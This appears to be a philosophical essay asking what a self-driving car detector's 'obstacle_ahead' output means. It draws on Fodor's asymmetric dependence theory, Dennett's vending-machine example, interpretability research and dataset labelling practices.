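In an example of Fodor's that Boghossian quotes, cats sometimes cause a person's "cow" symbol. Cats can cause it only because cows do, whereas cows would cause it even if cats did not. The symbol therefore means "cow", and a token caused by a cat is false. A symbol that really means "vehicle or pedestrian" is different, because its responses to lorries and to children do not depend on each other.

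This allows for error without a list of normal conditions or a learning period like Dretske's, and it doesn't rely on frequencies. Bags set "obstacle_ahead" slightly more reliably than obstacles do, but the symbol could still mean "obstacle" if bags set it only because obstacles do.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Similarly, the detector in *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (2022) learned to respond to real obstacles from synthetic ones inserted into road images, but that is no reason to think its output means "synthetic obstacle".

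Fodor sometimes compares imaginary situations to work out which connection depends on which, though he distrusts the method. By this test, "cow" means cow if a situation in which only cows cause the symbol is closer to the actual one than any in which other things cause it and cows don't. Engineers can create some of these situations for a neural network, whereas we can usually only speculate about them for a brain.

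### Four ways to break the connections

Suppose shadows and obstacles both set "obstacle_ahead" through a shared visual cue, a dark shape with a sharp lower edge. For the symbol to mean "obstacle", the shadow response must depend on the obstacle response, but not the reverse. Engineers could test this by disabling one response and checking whether the other remains.

Engineers could retrain the network on shadows labelled as clear. If it learns to use another cue, such as the road texture that continues through a shadow, it may stop responding to shadows but still respond to crates. They could instead train it again from scratch without the obstacle labels, so that every training image counts as clear. The network would then learn to keep the symbol off, whatever was on the road.

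Another way is to change the obstacles and leave the network alone. If people painted every crate and car to hide its lower edge, obstacles would stop setting the symbol, but shadows would still set it. Finally, engineers could make the network insensitive to the cue, perhaps by altering its internal activity. If the symbol can be set only through that cue, the network would stop responding to obstacles and shadows at the same time.

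| Intervention | Shadow response | Obstacle response | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with shadows labelled clear | Can disappear | Can remain | Obstacles do not need the shadow response |
| Withhold obstacle labels | Never develops | Never develops | Shadows need the obstacle response, but only historically |
| Change how obstacles look | Remains | Disappears | Shadows do not need the obstacle response |
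| Delete the shared cue | Disappears | Disappears | Both responses need the cue |

Retraining shows that the obstacle response can survive without the shadow response, which is half of what Fodor needs. He also needs the shadow response to depend on the obstacle response. Withholding the labels doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the shadow response developed from training on obstacles, and the third condition excludes facts about history.

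The last two interventions favour the cue as the symbol's content. Deleting the cue removes the responses to both obstacles and shadows, so both responses depend on it. Changing how obstacles look leaves the cue's effect intact, so that effect doesn't depend on obstacles. If the cue is the content, the symbol means "dark shape with a sharp lower edge", and the tokens that shadows cause are true.

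A defender of Fodor could instead use retraining to break the shadow response, which leaves the obstacle response in place, and delete the cue to break the obstacle response, which removes the shadow response too. This produces the asymmetry the theory requires. In *Covariance II*, Cummins notices the same move in Fodor's treatment of someone who mistakes shrews for mice. It works only if we judge the two halves of the asymmetry by different rules. Cummins has no decisive argument against doing this, but finds it hard to believe that a symbol means "mouse" because of such a contrived pair of conditions.

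The objection is even more serious because the opposite rules for breaking each response give the opposite answer. If we break the shadow response by deleting the cue, we also lose the obstacle response, but we can break the obstacle response by repainting the obstacles and keep the shadow response. By these rules, "obstacle_ahead" means "shadow". That result is unacceptable, but a defender of the theory needs a reason to reject it that doesn't assume the symbol is about obstacles.

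Retraining the network may be a smaller change than repainting every crate and car, and so may create a situation closer to the actual one. But engineers could also retrain it with shadows labelled as obstacles and obstacles labelled as clear. That would probably leave only the shadow response, and it isn't obvious which of the two retrained networks is closer to the present one.

*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* presents a more general version of the difficulty. The mechanism by which Xs cause a symbol usually has a part that the symbol's other causes do not share. If that part is removed, Xs no longer cause the symbol, but the other causes still do. For a crate, that part includes the way light reflects off its surfaces, which repainting changes.

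Fodor replies to arguments of this kind in a passage quoted in Rønning's *Naturalizing Meaning* (2008). He holds that lawful relations between properties are more basic than facts about what would happen to particular things, and that we can know such a relation holds without knowing which of these facts follow from it. So the theory need not yield the same result for every intervention. But if we can't tell from interventions which law depends on which, it is unclear how anyone could find this out for a real detector.

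### What happened when researchers retrained networks or edited images

In *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026) did something close to the first intervention. They trained a network to find barriers, cones and vertical panels at roadworks. At first only 10 per cent of the training images contained none of these objects, and the network gave many false alarms. The team ran it on about 20 hours of recorded driving and checked by hand the roughly 100,000 frames in which it had reported something. They then added more than 3,200 problematic frames to the training data as hard negatives, which are examples without the target that a detector tends to get wrong.

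Background images then made up over 60 per cent of the data. The new network gave over 80 per cent fewer false alarms and 25 per cent fewer misses than one trained with the 10 per cent share. If the imaginary detector improved by the same proportions, its 199 false alarms would fall to fewer than 40 and its 20 misses to 15.

This is good evidence that a detector can lose most of its false alarms and keep its response to the right objects, though the experiment did not single out shadows. It doesn't show that training can completely break the connection between false alarms and correct responses. To remove nearly all the remaining false alarms, the team used confidence thresholds of 0.7 and 0.75, which also reduced the share of barriers detected from about 90 to about 75 per cent.

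*GHOST* (2025) describes a similar result for a model that answers questions about images. The researchers generated images that led such models to report objects that were not there, then retrained the model on some of them. Its score on a test of false object reports improved from 88.7 to 93.2, while its score on general questions barely changed, from 89.5 to 89.4. But the researchers also included images that did contain the objects, so that the model would continue to recognize them. The model may still respond correctly to real objects partly because of those added images.

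Without such protection, a detector can lose responses that nobody meant to remove. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) reports that detectors became worse at finding some objects they could already find after being retrained with labels that left those objects out. The detectors may have learned to treat the unlabelled objects as background, but blocking the main route for this recovered only 4.6 to 15.7 per cent of the loss, although one of the two detector designs had a second such route that stayed open. This is similar to withholding obstacle labels, except that the labels were removed after the network had learned to use them.

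*How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) provides the clearest evidence on how changing an obstacle's appearance affects detection. It studied MonoDepth, a network that estimates the distance to everything in a road image. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road scenes, the network treated them as flat road. When they added a shadow beneath each object, the network detected both, though only the lower part of the fridge. It also detected a plain black triangle. The network still detected an almost complete car after they removed everything except its bottom and side edges, but once they removed the bottom edge too, it detected two separate thin objects.

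In nearly all the training images, the shadow under a car gave it a dark lower edge. This network's response to many obstacles therefore seems to depend on a shadow, which is almost the reverse of what Fodor's theory requires. The result may not apply to newer detectors, since the experiment covered one network trained on one dataset. Other cues also mattered. Removing colour from the images increased the network's average relative error only from 0.124 to 0.130, but replacing each object with a flat patch of its class's average colour increased it to 0.244.

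A network that uses several cues might still respond to obstacles after losing the cue that obstacles share with shadows. That cue would then no longer be the content of the response. But deleting a cue completely is difficult. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports an attempt to remove fragile features from training images. These features help a network classify images, but tiny changes to an image can disrupt them. Networks trained on the altered images were harder to fool with such changes.

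Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found a much smaller improvement than direct training against such changes could achieve. Under attacks of one fixed strength, the network trained on altered images was right 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained to resist attacks. They also found that the altered images still contained fragile features. If an attempt to delete a cue fails in this way, a response that depends on the cue could look independent of it.

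### Microelectrodes and crafted patterns

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that some causes bypass the ordinary connections. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, microelectrodes in the right part of a brain could presumably produce the "dog" state whether or not dogs can. If so, not every other cause of the state depends on dogs being able to cause it, and the state fails the second condition. In a vehicle, a memory fault could similarly set "obstacle_ahead" without using the camera or the network.

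Patterns that attackers craft to fool a network are less like microelectrodes than they first appear. Crawford and colleagues distinguish patterns that exploit features the network learned from its data from patterns that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. They randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images of both kinds. About 95 per cent of ordinary crafted images kept their effect. They also crafted images to fool one network but not others trained in the same way from different random starting points. About 4 per cent of these kept their effect, and the network labelled about 86 per cent correctly again.

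Patterns of the first kind resemble shadows because they work through features that also help the network recognize real objects. Patterns of the second kind are more like microelectrodes, but they enter through the camera, so a defender can't exclude them by counting only causes that use the normal sensory route.

The second condition concerns only things that actually cause the symbol, so an attack that nobody has carried out doesn't matter. This saves the theory in most cases, but it has an odd consequence. If the symbol met Fodor's conditions for meaning "obstacle", it would stop meeting them the first time someone successfully exploited a blind spot, even though nothing about its normal use had changed.

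In *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, Uslu (2024) argues that Fodor's theory may overcome this objection and two others. One could claim, for instance, that even drugs and brain injuries produce a symbol only because its normal cause does, but Uslu concedes that there seems to be no concrete evidence for this. The claim is false for a memory fault in a vehicle, because the fault would set the symbol even if the camera were disconnected.

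### Jade, bags and images

Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. Suppose a symbol responded to both at that time. If either mineral had stopped causing the symbol, the other would have stopped too. Because each connection depends on the other, the symbol could mean neither mineral under Fodor's conditions. It could not mean "jade" either, because its connection with jade would have failed whenever its connection with either mineral did.

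A bag and a crate 60 metres away may look the same to a single camera. Better images might let engineers separate the two, and then one connection could depend on the other without the reverse being true. But if the camera is too coarse for any retraining to succeed, the symbol means neither "obstacle" nor "bag" on this account. Cummins similarly argues that even people who are experts on the difference between two things may be unable to tell them apart, in which case anything that breaks the connection to one also breaks the connection to the other.

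Fodor later required that Xs must actually have caused some of the symbol's tokens, which excludes some lookalikes. Boghossian had imagined ABC, a substance found on Pluto that humans could never distinguish from water. Since ABC has never caused anyone to think "water", the condition excludes it. Boghossian answers that there might also be traces of ABC in our rivers, where it would occasionally cause such thoughts without becoming part of what "water" means. The condition doesn't exclude bags either, because they have already set "obstacle_ahead" 99 times.

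The condition also makes it harder to explain symbols for things that don't exist or haven't yet happened. Boghossian's example is "unicorn". A vehicle might likewise learn the symbol "bridge_collapsed_ahead" entirely from simulated images. On the amended theory, the symbol could not get that meaning until a vehicle had encountered a real collapsed bridge.

The distality problem arises here too. If obstacles set the symbol only by way of certain images, then obstacles couldn't set it if those images didn't. But the images could still set it if obstacles no longer produced them, so the symbol seems to mean the image. Fodor replies that almost any glimpse or smell could make someone think of a cow, given suitable background beliefs. The list of stimuli is therefore open-ended, and he denies that a basic symbol can mean an open-ended disjunction.

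Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge this reply and a second one by Fodor. Even if the first reply works for people, it is weak for a detector with frozen weights, because the detector has no background beliefs that could add new images to the list.

### Where the dependence comes from

Another objection is that the dependence, where it exists, results from meaning and so can't explain meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why foxes should be able to cause a certain chemical event in the brain only because dogs can. The natural answer, that the event means "dog" and we associate foxes with dogs, relies on the meaning that the theory is supposed to explain.

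A defender of this claim can partly explain the shadow response without mentioning meaning, because training made the network sensitive to a cue that shadows share with obstacles. This explains why the shadow response depends on the cue, but not why it should depend on the obstacle response. The best evidence that it does is that engineers can remove the shadow response and keep the obstacle response. However, they do this by choosing labels, and they choose those labels because they already use the symbol to mean "obstacle".

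In a passage Cummins quotes, Fodor answers a related worry by saying that a theory of content needs only the right connection between symbol and world, whatever mechanism maintains it. The mechanism may involve people's thoughts and intentions, as long as we can describe the connection without mentioning them. Cummins objects that this identifies the connection without explaining it. He compares it to defining caloric, the fluid that early physicists thought heat was, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. The definition isn't circular, but someone who learns it still doesn't know what caloric is.

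## Can looking inside the network settle the question?

Retraining a detector shows how its outputs could have been different. Engineers can also record the activity of every unit in a neural network and switch units off one at a time. If the outputs leave open whether "obstacle_ahead" means "obstacle" or "obstacle or shadow", perhaps we can settle the question by examining how the network gets from image to symbol.

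Any attempt to settle the question by looking inside the network has to separate a vehicle from its content. The vehicle is what does the representing, such as a pattern of activation (the numbers that a group of units produces for an image). The content is the condition it represents, such as a crate in the lane. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" for both. "We found a shadow feature" may mean that certain units become active when there is a shadow, which measurements can establish. It may also mean that those units represent shadows, and establishing that also requires a theory of content.

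### Two networks with the same outputs

Suppose two networks give the same output for every image and match the imaginary detector's table exactly. The late-joining network has an obstacle unit and a shadow unit, and it sets the symbol if either is active. The single-feature network has one unit that responds to dark shapes with a sharp lower edge. Bags trigger the symbol through the obstacle unit in the late-joining network and through the dark-shape unit in the single-feature network.

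| Network | Unit switched off | Tokens that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Late-joining | Shadow unit | 1,079 (980 from obstacles, 99 from bags) |
| Late-joining | Obstacle unit | 100, all from shadows |
| Single-feature | Dark-shape unit | 0 |

The late-joining design supports the disjunctive content "obstacle or shadow", because neither response depends on the other. This is strange, since the network that can tell shadows from obstacles is the one whose symbol covers both. But obstacles usually have shadows beneath them, so training may have connected the shadow unit to the output because a shadow is evidence of an obstacle. The symbol would then mean "obstacle", even with the same wiring, and a shadow on an empty road would be misleading evidence.

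The single-feature design counts against "obstacle or shadow", because nothing in the network corresponds to the two halves of the disjunction. It supports "dark shape with a sharp lower edge" but doesn't exclude "obstacle", since the network may just use the dark shape to recognize obstacles.

### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activation represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Harding wrote mainly about language models, but the criteria and their tests apply to other neural networks.

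To test whether a pattern of activations carries information about a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and predicts whether the property is present. The pattern passes if the probe also does well on new inputs. We can score a probe that reads only whether the dark-shape unit is on by counting its correct answers, which is simpler than Harding's score. The probe is correct for "obstacle" in 9,781 of the 10,000 situations and for "obstacle or bag" in 9,879. It is correct for "obstacle or shadow" in only 7,981, because most shadows leave the unit off. If we count only shadows of the sort that set the symbol, the figure rises to 9,881. The test therefore excludes "obstacle or shadow" when all shadows count, but it doesn't exclude the other three candidates.

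To test whether a network uses information about a property, researchers alter its activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. If the network's output then gets worse in a way that fits the lost information, the network was using it. For example, if a language model loses the information about whether a subject is singular, its probabilities for "is" and "are" should move closer together. If it switches to "was" instead, the researchers have probably disturbed something else.

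In the late-joining network, researchers can weaken the shadow unit without touching the obstacle unit to show that the output depends on both. This isn't possible in the single-feature network, where probes for "obstacle" and for "obstacle or shadow of the sort that sets the symbol" read the same unit, so any change to it that disrupts one probe also disrupts the other. Harding accepts that in some such cases it may be genuinely indeterminate which property the pattern represents.

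In both networks, the symbol itself is a single value that is either on or off, so any change to it affects every candidate content at once. The test for use can therefore distinguish between candidate contents for units inside the late-joining network, but not for the output that the controller receives.

The test for misrepresentation is to move the activations towards the truth and check whether the output improves. Suppose a shadow has activated the dark-shape unit. Switching the unit off removes the token, which improves the output if the task is to report obstacles but worsens it if the task is to report dark shapes. Harding stipulates the task, partly to avoid the question of how a model's states could be about the world independently of human interpretation. This is sensible for explaining why a model fails at a given task, but it means that the test cannot establish whether tokens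 caused by shadows are errors, because stipulating the task already settles that.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that criteria tied to one task lose generality. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success and failure. Even if this is right for language models, a theory of what "obstacle_ahead" represents still has to allow for misrepresentation.

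### Units that respond to unrelated things

Real networks are less tidy than the two imaginary ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the term "polysemantic" for units that respond to many unrelated things, a possibility that Geoffrey Hinton had discussed by 1981. One well-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, the image classifier examined in *Zoom In* (2020). According to the introductory website AISafety.info, this unit responds to a cat's face, a cat's legs or the front of a car. The evidence comes from feature visualizations, images that researchers generate to activate a unit strongly. Cats and cars share no known underlying property that would explain the response.

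One could say that this unit represents "cat or car front", as the crude causal theory would. The usual alternative is superposition, in which a network encodes more properties than it has units by giving each property an overlapping pattern across several units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows that small artificial networks do this. On this reading, the unit belongs to several vehicles, one of which may mean "cat" and another "car", rather than being one vehicle with a disjunctive content.

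Researchers have to work out case by case which reading is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that polysemantic units also arise in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network.

Later methods support the idea that single units are often the wrong vehicles to examine. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few patterns from a long list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of that classifier. The method split some polysemantic units into patterns with more uniform triggers and revealed curve detectors that no individual unit had shown. *PURE* (2024) instead separates a unit's triggers by finding the different circuits that feed it.

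But these methods don't produce a unique list of parts. Williams and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder finds more or fewer patterns depending on the experimenter's choices, with no principled way to choose between the results. A short list for a road detector might contain one pattern for dark shapes, while a longer list might contain separate patterns for crates and shadows. Whether the detector counts as single-feature or late-joining would then depend partly on the length of the list. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that the method cannot separate two properties that always vary together in the data.

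When two properties activate the same unit, later parts of the network have to distinguish them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a hypothetical language model with 100 units that each respond to both some feature of Python code and some feature of romance novels. The model would need further circuitry to determine which was present. The controller receives only the symbol "obstacle_ahead", so it cannot distinguish the symbol's possible causes in a similar way. So even if superposition explains some mixed units inside the detector, it cannot explain away the mixed causes of the detector's output.

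### Matching the network to an algorithm

Instead of examining units separately, we can ask what computation the whole network performs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define this precisely. Let *L* be the network and *H* a simpler algorithm. A translation τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω turns each change *i* that researchers might make to the network into a change to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every such change,

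τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)).

In other words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

The content of an internal state then comes from its place in the algorithm. Suppose a network is given two shapes and two faces, and has to output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. An algorithm for this might compare the shapes, compare the faces and then compare the two results. If this algorithm is an abstraction of the network, the internal state that corresponds to the face comparison represents whether the faces have the same expression.

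Errors are harder to account for. The algorithm "set the symbol if there is an obstacle" differs from the imaginary detector in 219 of the 10,000 situations. An algorithm that also lists the exact shadows, bags and missed obstacles matches it in all of them. Strictly speaking, the detector implements the longer algorithm, under which none of its outputs is a misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues discuss this difficulty and conclude that misrepresentation by intermediate states seems to require us to prefer some abstractions to others that may be more accurate.

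They suggest reasons for such a preference. One is that a larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, but a detector with frozen weights does not correct itself. Another is that a simpler algorithm might predict new cases better. That is a good reason to reject a long list of particular shadows, but it gives little support to "obstacle", because "set the symbol if there is a dark shape with a sharp lower edge" is just as simple. If the detector has the single-feature design, that rule will also predict its response to new shadows better than "obstacle" does.

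Applying the account here also raises a more basic problem. Geiger and colleagues simplify their discussion by assuming that a system's inputs and outputs already have content, and ask what the states in between mean. Since "obstacle_ahead" is an output, using their account would mean assuming the content in dispute.

Geiger and colleagues also discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others. If we allow any translation, a network that performs a task correctly and meets some mild conditions, including being large enough, implements every algorithm for that task. Two sufficiently large detectors with the same outputs could then each count as both late-joining and single-feature. The translations this requires are extremely contrived, and Geiger and colleagues answer that a good explanation should predict what a network does with new inputs. That gives engineers a reason to prefer simple translations.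 It also makes claims about representation depend partly on what we want to explain, which is awkward for a theory of original content.

### Agreement between networks

Networks with different designs and training data may develop similar internal structures, but comparing them to settle the question faces the same objection that Landau and Keren raise against claims of convergence. The usual measures show whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Two detectors might both place a certain shadow close to a crate, and so agree perfectly, without giving us any reason to call that closeness correct or mistaken.

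Some of the reported agreement is also due to chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wider networks get higher similarity scores even when they are unrelated. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded and measured how much similarity remained.

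Across 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, the correction lowered the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models.

Landau and Keren say this result is about accidental correlations between activations and the properties under investigation. But Gröger and colleagues measured similarity between networks, so their result doesn't directly show that a supposed shadow unit tracks shadows by chance. The agreement about neighbours that survived the correction doesn't determine any content either, since networks that share a mistake would also agree about neighbours.

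### The problem one level down

In the imaginary late-joining network, the names "obstacle unit" and "shadow unit" were stipulated. In a real network, researchers usually name a unit or pattern after the inputs that activate it, which relies on covariation again. The so-called obstacle unit responds to 980 obstacles and 99 bags, so it could mean "obstacle", "obstacle or bag", or a certain kind of image. The disjunction and distality problems therefore arise for the internal unit as they did for the output.

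Better labels would not solve this, because even a description that predicts a unit's activity perfectly would only identify what activates it. Joshi and colleagues also note that automatically written descriptions of features can score well even on random structure. We could try to explain the unit's content by the units that feed it, but we would then have to explain their contents too, and so on back to the camera's pixels, where nothing distinguishes an obstacle from a picture of one.

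The best reply is to look at a state's effects instead of its causes. Landau and Keren recommend asking what later parts of a system do with a state, and the strictest notion of representation that Baker and colleagues describe requires the system to use it. This considerably narrows the candidates for what the state represents. Suppose a later component uses the dark shape's position to work out where the car must stop. That calculation makes sense for something standing on the road, but not for an image inside the camera. If another component used the shadow unit to adjust the camera's exposure, that would be some evidence that the unit represents shadows.

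The way the controller uses the symbol is less help in deciding whether it means "obstacle" or "obstacle or shadow", because the controller brakes in response to every token. The braking is useful when there is an obstacle and useless when there is only a shadow. But to count the first case as a success and the second as a failure, we have to know what the braking is for, and we can't learn that by measuring the network's activations.

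## Does the symbol simply mean what its makers say it means?

The engineers can tell us what the braking is for, so we don't have to measure activations to find out. They connected "obstacle_ahead" to the brakes so that the car would stop for obstacles, and named the symbol accordingly. Perhaps those decisions are enough to give the symbol its meaning. It would then have derived content, like a percent sign or a stop sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the meanings of such signs to collective arrangements among people, and a development team can make such an arrangement.

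If the engineers stipulate that the symbol means "there is an obstacle ahead", all 199 tokens caused by shadows and bags are false, and the symbol is wrongly off for 20 obstacles. The disjunction problem then doesn't arise, because nobody stipulated "obstacle or shadow or bag". The distality problem doesn't arise either, because the engineers were talking about the road, not an image. It also doesn't matter that bags set the symbol slightly more dependably than obstacles do.

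In setting out an older argument about symbolic AI programs, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the drawback of meaning that depends on people: "Take out the interpreter, and no meaning is to be found." This drawback matters if we want to know whether a machine has thoughts of its own, but much less for a signal that engineers designed for a controller they also designed.

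### A coin detector in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) describes a simple case of derived content, the part of an American vending machine that accepts or rejects coins. He calls it a "two-bitser", after the slang for a quarter. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a certain physical state, Q, and accepts the coin. It also enters Q for some worthless metal slugs, and it sometimes rejects good quarters.

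Someone who knew enough physics could predict which slugs would trigger Q, so slugs are connected to Q as lawfully as quarters are. Dennett concludes that only the shared intention of the people who design, build, own and use the device makes it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector. They could develop a more sensitive device, but it isn't worth the money if slugs are rare.

Then someone ships the device to Panama. Standard vending machines cannot distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. The device still enters the same state for the same objects, but in Panama the quarter-balboas are the right coins and a US quarter counts as a slug. The state is now an error when a US quarter causes it, rather than when a quarter-balboa does, although nothing inside the device has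 changed.

Similarly, suppose a city installs the imaginary detector in a vehicle that collects plastic bags and connects the symbol to a scoop. In the same 10,000 situations, the network would produce the same 1,179 tokens. The 99 tokens from bags would be correct, and the other 1,080, including every token from a real obstacle, would be false alarms. The network would miss only one bag in a hundred, but the false alarms would make it a very poor bag detector.

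Dennett asks when the meaning changes, and whether the device, after ten years of accepting quarters, mistakes its first balboa for a quarter. He answers that it depends on whether someone chose the device for its ability to detect balboas. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder did, the first acceptance is correct. If the device arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, and later ones mean "balboa" once people have begun to use the device.

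A symbol's meaning therefore depends more on how it is used than on what its makers called it. A team that moves a perception network from a car to a delivery robot is in the same position as the franchise-holder. The variable may still be named "obstacle_ahead", but that name records only what an earlier team wanted it to mean.

### Is there a deeper fact?

Dennett does not think that anyone's intentions conclusively settle the matter. A person may set out to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. Even the franchise-holder's choice needs interpreting, since the franchise-holder may be a fool. Dennett argues that it is better to look at what a device is good at. If that supports two interpretations equally well, no deeper fact decides between them.

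Dennett gives the example of circuits, found in many animals, that respond to patterns with vertical symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that animals have them because, in nature, almost the only thing that looks symmetrical in this way is another animal facing you. We could say that the circuit signals symmetry on the retina, in which case it would hardly ever be wrong. Or we could say that it signals, roughly, that someone is looking at you, and accept some false alarms in exchange for a fast and simple warning. Dennett prefers the second description because it explains why the circuit is useful. By the same reasoning, a network that responds to dark shapes with a sharp lower edge signals obstacles, using those shapes as an easily detected cue.

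More controversially, Dennett applies this to people. He imagines building a robot to protect your sleeping body until 2401. It would have to make plans, find energy and form alliances without you. If its states have only derived content because you built it for a purpose, then ours do too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. Natural selection left no written record of what each part of us is for, so Dennett expects some questions about the content of our thoughts to have no answer.

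Fodor and Dretske agree with Dennett about vending machines but not about minds. When Dennett raised the example in conversation, Fodor called it irrelevant, saying that artefacts have only derived content. In a draft that Dennett quotes, Fodor is willing to accept that English words represent things only because we intend to communicate our thoughts with them, but he holds that the content of thoughts is not derived in this way. Dretske complains that a function people assign is "tainted" by their purposes and beliefs, which already have content.

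This is a good argument against treating all content as stipulated. Dennett replies that the chain ends with natural selection, which gives things functions without representing anything. But the argument shows only that the engineers' word "obstacle" must get its meaning from somewhere, so "obstacle_ahead" can have derived content whichever side is right.

The disagreement affects cases that the engineers never considered. Dennett describes a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. When visitors show them acetylene, a related gas, they call it glug too. Philosophers who believe in determinate original content hold that there was already a fact about whether "glug" applied to acetylene. Dennett holds that there was no such fact until the tribe learned some chemistry and chose. A team that has never thought about drifting bags may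 be in a similar position. Whichever view is right, the team can't look up the answer and will have to write one down.

Dretske told Dennett that we could create an artefact that acquired original content by learning, though not one that had it from the start. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models, especially those fine-tuned on human feedback, already have meaning of this kind because their history connects them to the world in the right way. If a trained detector also qualifies, its symbol might have original content, such as "dark shape with a sharp lower edge", as well as the content its makers gave it.

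The meaning that makers give a symbol need not compete with the meaning it has within the detector. A farmer can use a dog's bark as a signal that there is a fox in the yard, whatever the dog thinks is there. If there is no fox, the signal was false for the farmer's purposes even if the dog made no mistake. Engineers who connect a detector to a controller use the symbol as the farmer uses the bark.

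### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that any theory of the kind Dretske and Fodor wanted will succeed. In the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan objects that none of the informational or function-based theories gives mental representations content as precise as we suppose they have. Egan argues that whatever natural relation holds between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and undetached parts of cows.

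A car's controller doesn't have to distinguish a crate from its undetached parts, because a car that stops for one stops for the other. It does have to distinguish a crate from a bag, so engineers need less precision than Egan's objection requires, but more than covariation provides.

In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) and elsewhere, Egan proposes that a computational theory explains a mechanism by specifying the mathematical function the mechanism computes. Claims about what the mechanism's states represent in the world belong to a gloss, an informal commentary that connects the mathematics to the ability we want to explain. For the detector, the theory would describe how the network turns pixel values into a score and compares the score with a threshold. That description would be the same in the car and in the bag-collecting vehicle, but the gloss would differ.

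On this view, an engineer trying to explain phantom braking might say that the network's output represents dark edges, while a colleague counting accidents says that it represents obstacles, and both could be right. Baker and colleagues similarly allow that what counts as a representation may depend on who is asking and why.

This freedom to vary the gloss is more useful in an explanation than in a specification. If a braking requirement used "obstacle_ahead" for crates on one page and for dark edges on the next, nobody could build a controller from it. Several teams can rely on the symbol only if someone chooses one gloss and everyone keeps to it.

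### Who does the stipulating?

It may be hard to identify a single maker who decides what the symbol means. One person writes the specification for the detector, another writes the instructions for labelling the training images, and annotators apply those instructions to thousands of scenes. These people may work for different companies.

nuScenes, a widely used collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, is a good example. The self-driving company nuTonomy recorded the scenes. Scale, a data-labelling company, describes its own contribution as including "deciding on the taxonomy and developing instructions for labelers". As Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain in *nuScenes Revisited*, Scale's quality checks went through several rounds that nobody outside the company has documented. The dataset's own team then checked the class of every tracked object and watched videos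 of the labelled scenes, which revealed several missing annotations. It also discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points. So the decision about whether something on the road gets a label passed through several hands, and partly depended on whether a laser or radar beam had hit it.

These people's decisions can differ. Suppose whoever wrote the imaginary detector's specification means "something the car must not hit", but the labelling instructions cover any solid object in the lane, including bags. Suppose also that the annotators, who see only photographs, mislabel 40 of the 100 shadows that set the symbol as objects, and make no other mistakes.

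| Whose decision counts | When a token is correct | False tokens | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification's author | There is something the car must not hit | 199 | 20 |
| The author of the labelling instructions | There is a solid object in the lane | 100 | 21 |
| The annotators | They labelled an object | 60 | 21 |

A company that scored this detector against its labels would report 60 false alarms. A controller engineer who had read only the specification would take this to mean that the detector produced 60 tokens when there was nothing to hit, but it actually produced 199.

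The specification is the best candidate for what determines the symbol's content, because the controller's engineers rely on it when they connect the symbol to the brakes. On this view, the labels are evidence about obstacles and may be wrong. But this works only if the specification says what an obstacle is. If it contains only the word "obstacle", the labelling instructions may be the most explicit statement of what counts as one.

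### Is a plastic bag an obstacle?

Labelling instructions can be very exact. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of street images from 50 cities. Its instructions for annotators count someone pushing a bicycle, or standing beside one with both legs on the same side, as a "person", and someone on the bicycle as a "rider". Under this rule, the woman in Tempe, who was pushing a bicycle, would have been labelled a "person".

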